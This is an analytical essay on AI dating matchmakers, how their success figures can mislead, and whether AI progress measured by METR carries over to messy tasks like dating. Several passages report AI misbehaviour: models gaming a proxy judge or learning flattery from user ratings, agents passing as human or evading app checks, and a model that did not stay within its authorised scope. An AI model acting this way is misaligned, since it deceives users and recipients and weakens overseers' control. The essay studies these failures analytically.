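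Companies differ in how openly they admit AI's limits in matchmaking. Overtone concedes that AI alone can't predict chemistry, according to Qazinform's *Hinge founder wants AI to find your perfect match*. Ditto simulates conversations between users before it pairs them. One of its founders said in KTVU's *UC Berkeley dropouts launch dating service to 'kill Tinder with AI'* that AI could do "like 99%" of the work of finding the best date among 500. He called this a hypothesis, which is accurate because simulated dates have predicted real ones only weakly.

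### Known and Ditto

Known launched its app in February 2026. It has no profiles, swiping or chat between users. *Known uses voice AI to help you go on more in-person dates* reports the company's claim that 80% of its introductions lead to a date, and adds that this is much higher than on swiping apps. The percentage depends on what Known counts as an introduction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its model proposes 1,000 pairs, both people agree in 100 cases, and 80 pairs meet. The rate is 80% if an introduction requires both people to agree, but 8% if every proposed pair counts. Marie Lansley, who didn't want to pay to meet a man Known suggested, would count as a failed introduction only under the second definition.

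The comparison with swiping apps has the same weakness. A match on Tinder takes two taps. If an introduction on Known means that two people have agreed to meet on a particular evening, it should be compared with a Tinder conversation in which both people have done the same. The $15 fee also makes people more likely to turn up, as the company itself points out, and it would do so even if the pairs were chosen at random. Known had not shared its user numbers with the Los Angeles Times, so nobody outside the company can tell how many introductions the 80% is based on.

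Ditto serves students through iMessage. In early 2026 it had more than 42,000 users, according to Global Dating Insights' *Ditto Raises $9.2M to Expand iMessage College Matchmaking*, after growing from one Californian campus to five. The company reports 12,000 dates, with 92% wanting a second. To judge how many people Ditto has made happy, we would need to know how many joined, how many of those it matched, how many met, and how many answered the question about a second date.

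Twelve thousand dates involve at most 24,000 people, so if the user and date counts cover the same period, at most 57% of users have had a date. If the people who went averaged three dates each, only 8,000 people went, or 19% of users. A student interviewed by the Daily Nexus (2026), a campus newspaper, had received a match from Ditto but had not gone on a date, so she counts as a matched user but is not included in the 92%.

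### Overtone, Bumble and Tinder

Overtone has the most prominent founder, Justin McLeod, who started Hinge. It plans to interview people aloud and offer each of them a few introductions. It has raised $18 million, partly from Hinge's owner, Match Group, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No profiles, no swiping’*. McLeod promised to launch in a few unnamed places before the end of 2026. No launch seems to have been reported by early December, so there is nothing to evaluate.

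Bee, the AI matchmaker Bumble announced in March 2026, does much less than the dating concierges that Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, once described. It interviews a user in private, looks for someone with similar values and goals, and tells both people why they might suit each other. It doesn't write messages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bumble launches AI matchmaker to address widespread dating app burnout* (2026). Wolfe Herd cites her own marriage in its favor. She says she wouldn't have swiped on her husband's profile, but an agent that could see how compatible they were might have brought them together. But she already knows they are compatible, whereas an agent in, say, 2014 would have had to pick him out from thousands of other men whose profiles she would also have rejected, nearly always rightly.

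The pilot started with a select group. NDTV Profit's *'What Won't Be Replaced By AI?'* reports that by August Bumble was actively using Bee in matching, and that Wolfe Herd told investors Bee's users were seeing more relevant matches. MarketBeat's *Bumble Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that the company's tests of a new way of sorting recommendations also produced more matches and chats. Both are early results based on proxy measures. Bumble was also testing new rules on who may write first and giving people longer than 24 hours to respond, so a rise in chats across the app would not show that Bee chooses well. The redesign meant to replace swiping has slipped from late 2026 to early 2027. The Daily Upside's *Where Is the Love?* (2026) reports that in the autumn Bumble agreed to a $1.3 billion sale that will take it private. Private companies generally have to publish less, so outsiders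 may learn even less about how Bee performs.

Tinder's Chemistry feature asks users questions and, with their permission, scans the photos on their phones for signs of their interests. It then shows them a few profiles a day. In July 2026 it was running in Australia and New Zealand. News Ghana's *Tinder Tests AI Feature to Combat User Burnout* reports that product tests, including Chemistry, cost Tinder $6 million in revenue in the last quarter of 2025. Tinder is therefore willing to lose money on the experiment, but that is not evidence that Chemistry finds people partners.

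Match Group (2026) announced in November that Tinder had more daily users in September than a year earlier, the first such increase in three and a half years. The chief executive pointed to early results from two features for meeting in groups and at events, and didn't mention Chemistry. Daily use is also a poor measure of how well an app finds people partners. It falls when two users become a couple and delete the app, and it can rise either because people enjoy the app or because they keep coming back after failing to find anyone.

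### People who like the matchmaker and have no date

Users can like an AI matchmaker even if it hasn't found them a partner. Urvashi Gormat, a 23-year-old in Bengaluru, told Hindustan Times' *Cheat code* that Wave, the AI companion of an Indian app called Wavelength, "really gets me". She chats with it about singers and concerts and complains to it about her day. Over a few months it suggested more than 30 men, but she had not found a partner. She said that the suggestions met everything on her list, but that people don't fall in love with lists. Her experience fits the research on stated preferences, though she is only one person and may still find a partner.

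Ankush Dharkar, 36, had tried Wavelength and another service, Knot.Dating, without going on a date through either. He blamed other users, whose conversations he found dry even when the app gave them prompts. If he is right, a better choice of partner would not have helped him much.

If Wavelength surveyed its users, Gormat might give it the top rating. She would also count as an active user with 30 suggestions. Payment is not much better evidence that a service works. Grindr, a dating app for LGBTQ+ people, says some users will pay $350 a month for its AI features because they save time and see a lot of value in them, but a user can believe this for months before finding out whether it is true.

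These interviews also collect only users' own accounts of themselves, which may be false. In Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026), Maia Haworth, a 27-year-old in Chicago, described a man from Hinge who was shorter than he had claimed and didn't have the job in his profile. A voice interview would let such a man say more about himself, but unless the company checks what he says, its model will use false information to match him with women.

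### How 46 happy people become 92%

A rate can depend a lot on who is counted. Suppose 1,000 people sign up for an AI matchmaker and 200 go on a first date. The company surveys those 200, asking whether they would like to see the other person again. Fifty reply, and 46 say yes.

| Group | People in it | The 46 who said yes, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Replied to the survey | 50 | 92% |
| Went on a date | 200 | 23% |
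| Signed up | 1,000 | 4.6% |

The company can truthfully advertise that 92% want a second date. But someone deciding whether to join would be one of the 1,000, so the last row is a better estimate of his chances. That row may still be too low, because some of the people who didn't reply may also have wanted a second date. Among the 200 who went on a date, the share who wanted another could be anywhere from 23%, if none of the people who didn't reply wanted one, to 98%, if all of them did.

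People who had a bad date are probably less likely to answer a cheerful message from the company that arranged it. If 30% of the 150 daters who didn't reply wanted to go out again, that would add 45 people to the 46, for a total of 91 out of 200, or about 46%.

A second date also requires both people to want one. If each person has a 46% chance of wanting one, independently of the other, both will want one after about 21% of first dates. So in this example, a service that advertises 92% would lead to a second date after about one in five first dates, and only a fifth of its users got a first date. The example doesn't show that Ditto's true figure is that low. A company whose 92% held for everyone who went on a date could show it by publishing how many people it asked and how many answered.

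## Whether progress on measurable tasks carries over

Many of these attempts used models that are now out of date, so a user might reasonably decide to wait for a better one. The benefit of waiting depends on whether the rapid progress in programming and mathematics carries over to tasks that computers cannot grade. The best-known measure of that progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models.

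### How METR measures a time horizon

METR describes a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to complete tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. The time horizon reflects task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

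To find the horizon, METR pays people with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts new results. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight attempts for earlier models.) Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of a task and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

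chance of success ÷ chance of failure = (h / t)^k.

When t equals h, both sides are 1, so success and failure are equally likely. An 80% chance of success is four times the 20% chance of failure, so the 80% horizon is the task length at which the left side equals 4.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A user who can accept only one failure in five, rather than one in two, must therefore give the model tasks less than a tenth as long.

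A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest values

In early 2026 the models began to exceed what METR's test could measure. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the true value could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks left to find its upper limit. In May METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

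At 80% success, METR's chart gives Mythos Preview about 4 hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If its 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, k would be 1, and we could use the formula to estimate the horizon at stricter levels:

| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | About 50 minutes |
| 99% | About 10 minutes |

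The last two rows are extrapolations. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short. Even so, the headline figure of 16 hours should not reassure someone who wants an agent to write to strangers unsupervised, because the bottom rows matter more for that use.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably with a 50% success rate. According to the same report, the length of task that AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In METR's original paper, the doubling time since 2019 was seven months, so progress on this measure has sped up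 considerably.

### What the tasks leave out

Until the November update, METR's tasks came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They were self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differ from real work. In those tasks, the agent didn't have to deal with other agents, rarely had to use a limited resource carefully, and seldom faced serious consequences for a mistake.

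In a search for a partner, unlike in measurable tasks, the other people have their own plans, the user has few free evenings, and one bad message can end a conversation. Lee adds that in real work the goal may change and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

METR's times also come from people who know nothing about the project before they start. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the work would often be much faster. In dating, the user's sister has that kind of knowledge. She might see in a minute that a man with a certain sense of humour will annoy her brother's friends, or that he always loses interest in people who agree with him. A stranger would need hours of questions to learn this.

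METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A six-month search for a partner is likewise mostly a series of short tasks rather than one six-month task, because replying to one match has little to do with replying to another, and each reply takes a person a few minutes. Models' time horizons passed that length long ago. Longer horizons should help more with work that draws on many exchanges, such as noticing after two months that the profile attracts the wrong people.

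METR doesn't claim that its results apply to all work. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that models which did well on hard technical problems could not reliably handle remote executive assistance, a job close to what a dating assistant does. Agents have improved at office tasks since then, but even the best fail to complete most of the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

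METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. A program can pass all its tests and still be so untidy that colleagues refuse to use it. Similarly, a first message might have the right name, the right length and a question about the woman's profile, and still give her no reason to answer.

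### Results from work inside AI companies

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published figures on how often agents finish the work its own researchers give them. These tasks are messier than METR's because nobody designed them as a test. In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave these estimates of how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
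|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports success rates of 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The communication figure looks promising for dating, though colleagues at OpenAI want the agent's work to succeed, and a match has no obligation to help it. TechRadar also reports that agents still showed weak judgment about research, and that work which looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to fix.

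Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks have misled forecasters. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, even after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's results to newer models are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted.

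We can check this roughly by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four percentages, treating each range as a single length near its middle. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. These estimates are crude, especially those for the 80% horizon, which extend the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones in the table. If they are about right, agents are getting much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, but only a little better at nearly always finishing short ones.

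That pattern matches the Princeton study of reliability, in which accuracy rose much faster than consistency. It is better news for people who want an agent to advise them than for people who want one to act for them.

Success rates could instead understate agents' improvement if, as agents get better, researchers give them harder tasks of the same length. Users might do the same, first asking an agent to suggest a restaurant and later trusting it to decide whom to invite.

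### Why training favours tasks with a score

Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. This works best when the score is quick and accurate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

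Relationships have both problems, and success is also rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of first dates lead to a lasting relationship with one version of a model and 5% do with a better version. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence, a company would need about 6,700 first dates for each version, and would then have to wait at least half a year to learn which relationships had lasted. If a coding model's success rate improved by the same proportion, from 40% to 50%, the company would need about 390 attempts per version and could have the results the same day.

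This is only one comparison between two versions, and training usually requires a great many scored attempts. The score would also be ambiguous. If a couple broke up after five months because one of them moved abroad, the agent might still have chosen well. If another couple stayed together unhappily, training would reward the agent for a bad choice.

A company could use second dates as an earlier reward, since they are more common than lasting relationships and the company would know about them within weeks. But a model trained to produce second dates might learn to favour charming people who don't want a relationship. The company could also let the model practise on simulated partners, which would give it a score immediately. The model would then learn what scores well in the simulation, which has so far been a poor guide to real attraction.

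### Rubrics and models as judges

Developers have proposed ways to score tasks that have no existing score. One is to write a rubric and have a second model check whether the output meets each requirement. For a first message, the rubric might require something specific from the woman's profile, only true statements about the user, and a question she could easily answer. Alternatively, the second model can compare two messages and pick the better one. Both methods give a score in seconds without sending anything to a real person.

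The score is still a proxy, and training can raise it without improving what people care about. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.3 with how much women would like the messages. If a model writes 100 drafts, the judge's top-scoring draft will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but women would on average like it only about 0.75 standard deviations more than a typical draft (0.3 × 2.5). With more training, the model may also learn to produce whatever the judge overrates, such as compliments, and the correlation itself may fall.

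So a lot depends on how good the judge is. In METR's November update, models graded philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Flirting is a different task, but it also has no answer key, and training on a poor judge's scores would teach the model the judge's mistakes. Using human judges would not completely solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to replies that flattered them, so a dating adviser trained on users' ratings could learn to tell users they were never to blame for bad dates.

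Models show some signs of improving at tasks without a clear score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which its researchers then graded. According to Newsroom America, the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's employees still didn't find any of the AI-designed tests useful, so a test can presumably reach a minimum standard without being worth running.

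Rubrics or model judges may have produced this improvement, but it could also have come from larger models, better surrounding software, or skills carried over from coding tasks. Carryover from coding would be the most encouraging for dating, because developers could keep training on tasks they can check and expect some benefit elsewhere.

An earlier study, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), seems to partly support that hope. It compared progress in areas that included self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. METR expects time horizons across economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. But the trends came from benchmarks, so the study can't show how quickly models improve in areas where nobody has found a way to score them.

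### Two papers that agents could not write

The CRUX project tested this more directly in July 2026. Its researchers asked the people who had written two unpublished papers on AI to write down their main research questions. They then gave agents the same questions, thousands of dollars for computing and model use, and six days. The agents couldn't find the answers online. The papers' writers, who had spent months on the same problems, judged what the agents wrote.

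In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. The researchers still rejected both of the agents' papers. Another attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the researchers, explain what went wrong. The agents proposed ideas that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When an automatic review found a weakness, they added a caveat instead of trying something new. Human reviewers later raised many of the same points. Both agents also stopped with hours left and more than half of their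 budget for using models unspent.

A dating agent could fail in much the same way. It might suggest looking for women outside Adam's usual circle, try this for one evening, get no replies and drop the idea. If he complained that his dates were going badly, it could add a warning to its weekly report and carry on as before. Its messages and bookings might all be fine, so a test of those skills would miss the problem.

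Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress, and they deliberately included collaborators who disagreed with them. Some team members think the agents failed because they lacked creativity, while others think the agents got stuck on their first ideas and couldn't use criticism. The second problem might be easier to fix, for example with software that makes the agent start again from a different idea every few days.

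### The case for messy tasks coming within reach

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reviewed the dispute in July 2026 (Wiblin 2026). He considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting when AI will match people across most work. He thinks the recent evidence for acceleration is impressive but less decisive than it first appears. As an example of how quickly informed opinion can change, he recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later called them "alien tools" that were transforming his profession.

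People who expect the gap to close think messy tasks are mostly harder tasks, which models will reach a little later. They can point to the trend in the length of tasks models can do. If GPT-6 Astra can do a week's work and this length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach a month of full-time work around July 2027 and half a year around April 2028. Anthropic was more cautious in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), writing that if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks.

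Naam's own figures are consistent with this. He notes that METR's times could be as much as ten times what an expert in the field would need. If so, a benchmark horizon that appears 33 times as long as a model's horizon on real tasks may be only about three times as long when we measure both the same way. At the pace METR has recently measured, a threefold increase takes less than six months. But horizons on real tasks would have to grow at that pace too, and Naam's main objection is that at 80% success they haven't.

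Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to speed up its own development. Each better model would do more of the research, so the next would arrive sooner. In November 2026 he said this "intelligence explosion" now seemed likely to happen in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If he is right, progress on messy tasks wouldn't have to come from today's training methods, because far more capable systems could invent better ones, including some for learning from rare and unclear results.

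The main new evidence for this comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that the finding led Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had expected a much smaller speed-up, to say that he had been seriously wrong. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the loop that Kokotajlo describes.)

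Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that part of the apparent speed-up was a one-off jump from an unusually large training run, and that without it progress is about 1.4 times as fast. Rodriguez points out that the estimate concerns easily graded tasks, so we don't know whether messier work has sped up as much. She adds that such measures can also miss progress. AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't started rising much faster, even though models have begun to solve famous open problems.

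### The case for a lasting gap

Kapoor and Narayanan think Kokotajlo's loop depends on the kind of work that agents failed at in their test. AI research requires people to choose promising questions and recognise when an approach isn't working. They accept that agents will speed up narrow work with a clear score, such as making existing models run more efficiently, but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress.

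They also appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If agents speed up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

If agents made half of a research project a hundred times faster, the whole project would be only about twice as fast, because people would still do the other half at the old speed. Similarly, a user whose agent wrote all his messages instantly would still have to spend weeks getting to know someone.

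This argument is weaker if agents soon learn to do the remaining half too. Kapoor and Narayanan leave open how quickly targeted training or better software could overcome the present failures. They write that even if these failures can be overcome, there may be further bottlenecks that nobody has recognised because they don't limit progress today.

Steve Newman, who took part in the CRUX test, had made a similar argument in August 2025 in *GPT-5*, published in his newsletter Second Thoughts. He described an agent that was supposed to be playing games but spent about five hours writing a spreadsheet and trying to share it, and he concluded that robust ability in the real world was still years away. Newer agents are much better at ordinary computer work, so such examples are dated. His more durable point is that each advance reveals a weakness that earlier models were too limited to show. For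 example, how a model set its priorities became a concern only once it could carry out a plan.

More recent models offer some support for this. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra has since come out, and the blogger Zvi, in *AI #197*, found it more intelligent but less useful in many ways. This is one user's impression, but someone looking for a partner would have good reason to worry about an agent that can do more but is worse at respecting limits.

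Newman's other argument from 2025 has held up less well. In *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, published in Second Thoughts, he wrote that METR's first study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. At the time, the length of tasks that AI could complete was doubling every seven months. It now grows more than three times as much in a year as it did then, so the same kind of data supports much faster forecasts, at least for software.

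Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's headline figure requires only 50% success and covers only software. He also thinks that many recent gains came from tools that run and check code, not from the models themselves. If so, progress in programming might not carry over to dating. An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, see the error and try again, but it can't test a first date in advance, and it gets no error message explaining why a date went badly.

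This argument is most convincing on reliability, where data from inside OpenAI support it. The claim that the gap will last is more speculative. On METR's test-design task, models went from clearly failing to borderline in a year, and nobody knows whether they will do it well after another year.

### What would change each side's mind

Some results expected over the next year could help settle this. If METR's 50% horizon doubles three more times by the end of 2027 but agents at OpenAI still can't reach an 80% success rate on half-hour tasks, people who expect agents with longer horizons to handle messy work should become much less confident. Kokotajlo should also reconsider if progress at AI companies falls back to its old rate even though agents are doing more of the research.

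Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat their test regularly. If expert reviewers, without knowing who wrote each paper, start accepting agents' papers as often as people's, the argument that agents lack research judgment would be much weaker. Marcus would have reason to reconsider if agents reached a high success rate, such as 95%, on tasks that take several hours and can't be checked automatically. Newman should change his mind if agents can run unfamiliar projects for weeks and new models stop failing in new ways.

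Evidence on whether progress carries over may arrive slowly. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. To establish a trend, METR needs people to grade the same kind of work by the same standard year after year, and whenever a new model succeeds at that work, METR needs harder work for them to grade.

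## Limits that better models would not remove, and how to test for them

Waiting for a better model helps only if today's agents fail for lack of skill, which is one of five things that can hold an agent back. The other four are that the available data may not show who will suit its user, recipients may refuse to deal with it, an app or a law may bar it, and other people's agents may cancel out its efforts. If Adam's agent finds him nobody this year because it forgets to answer his matches, next year's model will probably do better. But if nothing in the profiles indicates who will like him, a better model will improve the messages without finding him more suitable women.

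### Five limits and their signs

One model's results can't tell us which limit is at work, but a comparison of successive models on the same task might:

| Limit | Who or what could loosen it | What successive models' results would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Developers, with better models and software | Success rises with each model |
| Information | New kinds of data, such as short video calls | Messages improve, but no more first dates lead to a second |
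| Consent | The recipients themselves | Openly labelled agents meet the same refusals, however well they write |
| Access | App companies, courts and lawmakers | Success jumps or collapses when a rule changes, with no change of model |
| Competition | Apps that limit messages or match people centrally | The first users gain, and the gain shrinks as others get the same agent |

Success on long computer tasks has risen with most new models, so a lack of skill must have been a large part of what held those agents back. No company seems to have published comparable results for dating across successive models.

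The share of first dates that lead to a second can be a misleading measure of how well an agent chooses matches. An agent that writes more persuasive invitations will get more lukewarm women to agree to a date, so the share could fall even if the agent chooses just as well as before. Researchers should therefore also count second dates per user.

A better model can also appear to overcome a refusal when it has only become better at avoiding detection. If agents learn to pass for human, more recipients will reply to them without being any more willing to talk to an agent. Agents that learn to evade an app's checks will also succeed more often, even though the app still forbids them. To measure recipients' consent, researchers should count only replies to agents that identify themselves. Access is simpler, because Tinder and Hinge could permit an agent at any time by giving written consent.

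An app could also work around the refusals. In the Fledge.Love survey, where only 4–13% of random pairings would have worked, the most receptive quarter of users were much more willing to engage. An app could let agents contact only them, but this would exclude the other three-quarters. Leshchikova and colleagues estimate that letting people send an agent only if they would accept one themselves would roughly halve the number of successful contacts without making recipients more willing.

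### What a model learns from a real conversation

When a model predicts attraction badly, it is hard to tell whether the data don't contain the answer (an information limit) or the model interprets the data poorly (a skill limit). *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two by letting a model read a record of the first meeting itself.

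The researchers used recordings of video calls in which strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked each other. They built digital twins of 710 people, giving each twin the person's age, sex, education and personality scores, and excerpts from the person's calls with other partners. The twins of 355 pairs then held simulated first conversations. A model read these from each person's side and estimated how much the two had liked each other, then did the same with transcripts of the real calls.

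| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with how much the pair really liked each other |
|---|---|
| Both people's questionnaires | 0.24 |
| Simulated conversation | 0.28 |
| Transcript of the real call | 0.32 |
| Questionnaires plus the ratings each person gave and received in other calls | 0.33 |

The simulation did better here than in the speed-dating test described earlier. It contained some information that the questionnaires and past ratings lacked, and it no longer predicted liking when the researchers swapped in another pair's conversation. But a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in liking, and the model did no better even with the real conversation.

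Making the twins sound more like their owners made no clear difference in the main test. In a later, exploratory test, the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.09, as many of the twins began to repeat whole sentences. When judging on their owners' behalf, the twins identified which of the two people had liked the other more in only 53–54% of pairs, hardly better than chance.

Ye and colleagues blame the model's judgment more than the conversations. When they trained a small statistical formula to combine a twin's answers with its owner's past ratings, predictions improved by about 0.06, although chance could almost explain a gain of that size. If they are right, part of the apparent information limit comes from the model's lack of skill. A simple test would be to have each new model read the same 355 real calls. A score well above 0.32 would mean earlier models read them badly, while a score that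 stayed there for years would mean the transcripts probably hold little more. The data agreement kept the recordings off outside services, so the researchers used an open model with 27 billion parameters that they could run themselves. The calls were friendly chats, so the figures may not hold for dates.

### Ten thousand clones or two dates

In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) uses a mathematical model to examine whether an agent could make up for poor predictions by searching through far more people. Each person is a point in a space with one dimension for every trait that matters, and the closer two points are, the better the two people suit each other. A person's AI clone is the same point shifted by a random error. Liang compares two ways to find a match. The user either meets a few people and chooses the closest, or lets an app choose the person whose clone is closest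 to the user's clone.

Suppose people differ on one trait, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the user is at 0. The closest of m people the user meets is on average 1/(m + 1) away. If each clone is typically off by 0.05, the app's choice will on average be at least 0.056 away, however many clones it searches, because the errors determine which of the closest clones ranks first. The user would do slightly better by meeting seventeen people, with an average distance of 1/18. More accurate clones would lower the app's minimum, which approaches zero as the errors do.

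The barrier gets worse as the number of traits grows. In a simulation with 150 traits and somewhat larger errors, meeting two people worked better than searching 10,000 clones.

This is a weaker argument for going on dates than it sounds, because with so many traits neither method achieves much. In Liang's model with 150 traits, a random stranger is on average 0.993 away from the user, where 1 is the maximum, and the better of two strangers is 0.990 away, so nearly everyone is about equally unsuitable. The model also assumes that a person can judge compatibility perfectly after one meeting. Liang notes that the result matters less if a few traits mostly determine compatibility. An app would then do well to collect accurate answers about those traits.

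### When everyone sends twice as many messages

Competition is different from the other limits because an agent can work perfectly for each user and still do nothing for users as a group. Suppose that 100 men on an app each send ten messages a week, and that the women have time for 200 replies in total. A fifth of the messages get an answer, so each man receives two replies on average. Then some of the men get agents that send 20 messages a week. The women still have time for only 200 replies and choose which messages to answer at random, so the men with agents get more replies and the other men get fewer.

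| Men with an agent | Messages sent | Share answered | Replies to a man with an agent | Replies to a man without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20% | – | 2.0 |
| One | 1,010 | 19.8% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Half | 1,500 | 13.3% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| All | 2,000 | 10% | 2.0 | – |

The first man to get an agent doubles his replies. Once every man has one, each is back at two replies and is paying for an agent, while the women have twice as many messages to deal with. No man gains by giving up his agent, because he would get only one reply while the others kept theirs. Making all the messages twice as charming would not get the men more replies overall either, because the women would still have time for only 200.

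Real markets also suffer from crowding. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a paper on freight markets, cites work by Arnosti and colleagues showing that too many applications can make people on matching platforms worse off, and that limiting or redirecting applications reverses the harm. A dating app could cap the number of first messages per week, or charge for them. On dating apps, most first messages already go unanswered, and users mostly write to people more desirable than themselves, according to research that Leshchikova and colleagues cite.

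Competition does more damage when people want the same partners. Agents that can predict little except popularity all pursue the same few women, so better information about which particular people would be attracted to each other would also reduce competition.

Women could also have agents read all 2,000 messages and pass on the best. That would spare them the reading, but each woman would still have the same number of free evenings, so the men would compete for dates instead of replies.

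### Experiments on markets of agents

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) leaves open whether crowding would eliminate the gains from easier search. Two experiments partly answer the question, although neither involved dating.

The first, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), is a Microsoft study of a simulated market. Agents representing customers looked for a restaurant or a contractor that offered what the customer wanted at the lowest price, and other agents represented the businesses. The agents could search, write to one another, make offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

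When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary keyword search they did worse, though still better than picking the cheapest business with the right menu. Customers' total benefit also fell when the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models wrote to only a few businesses however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

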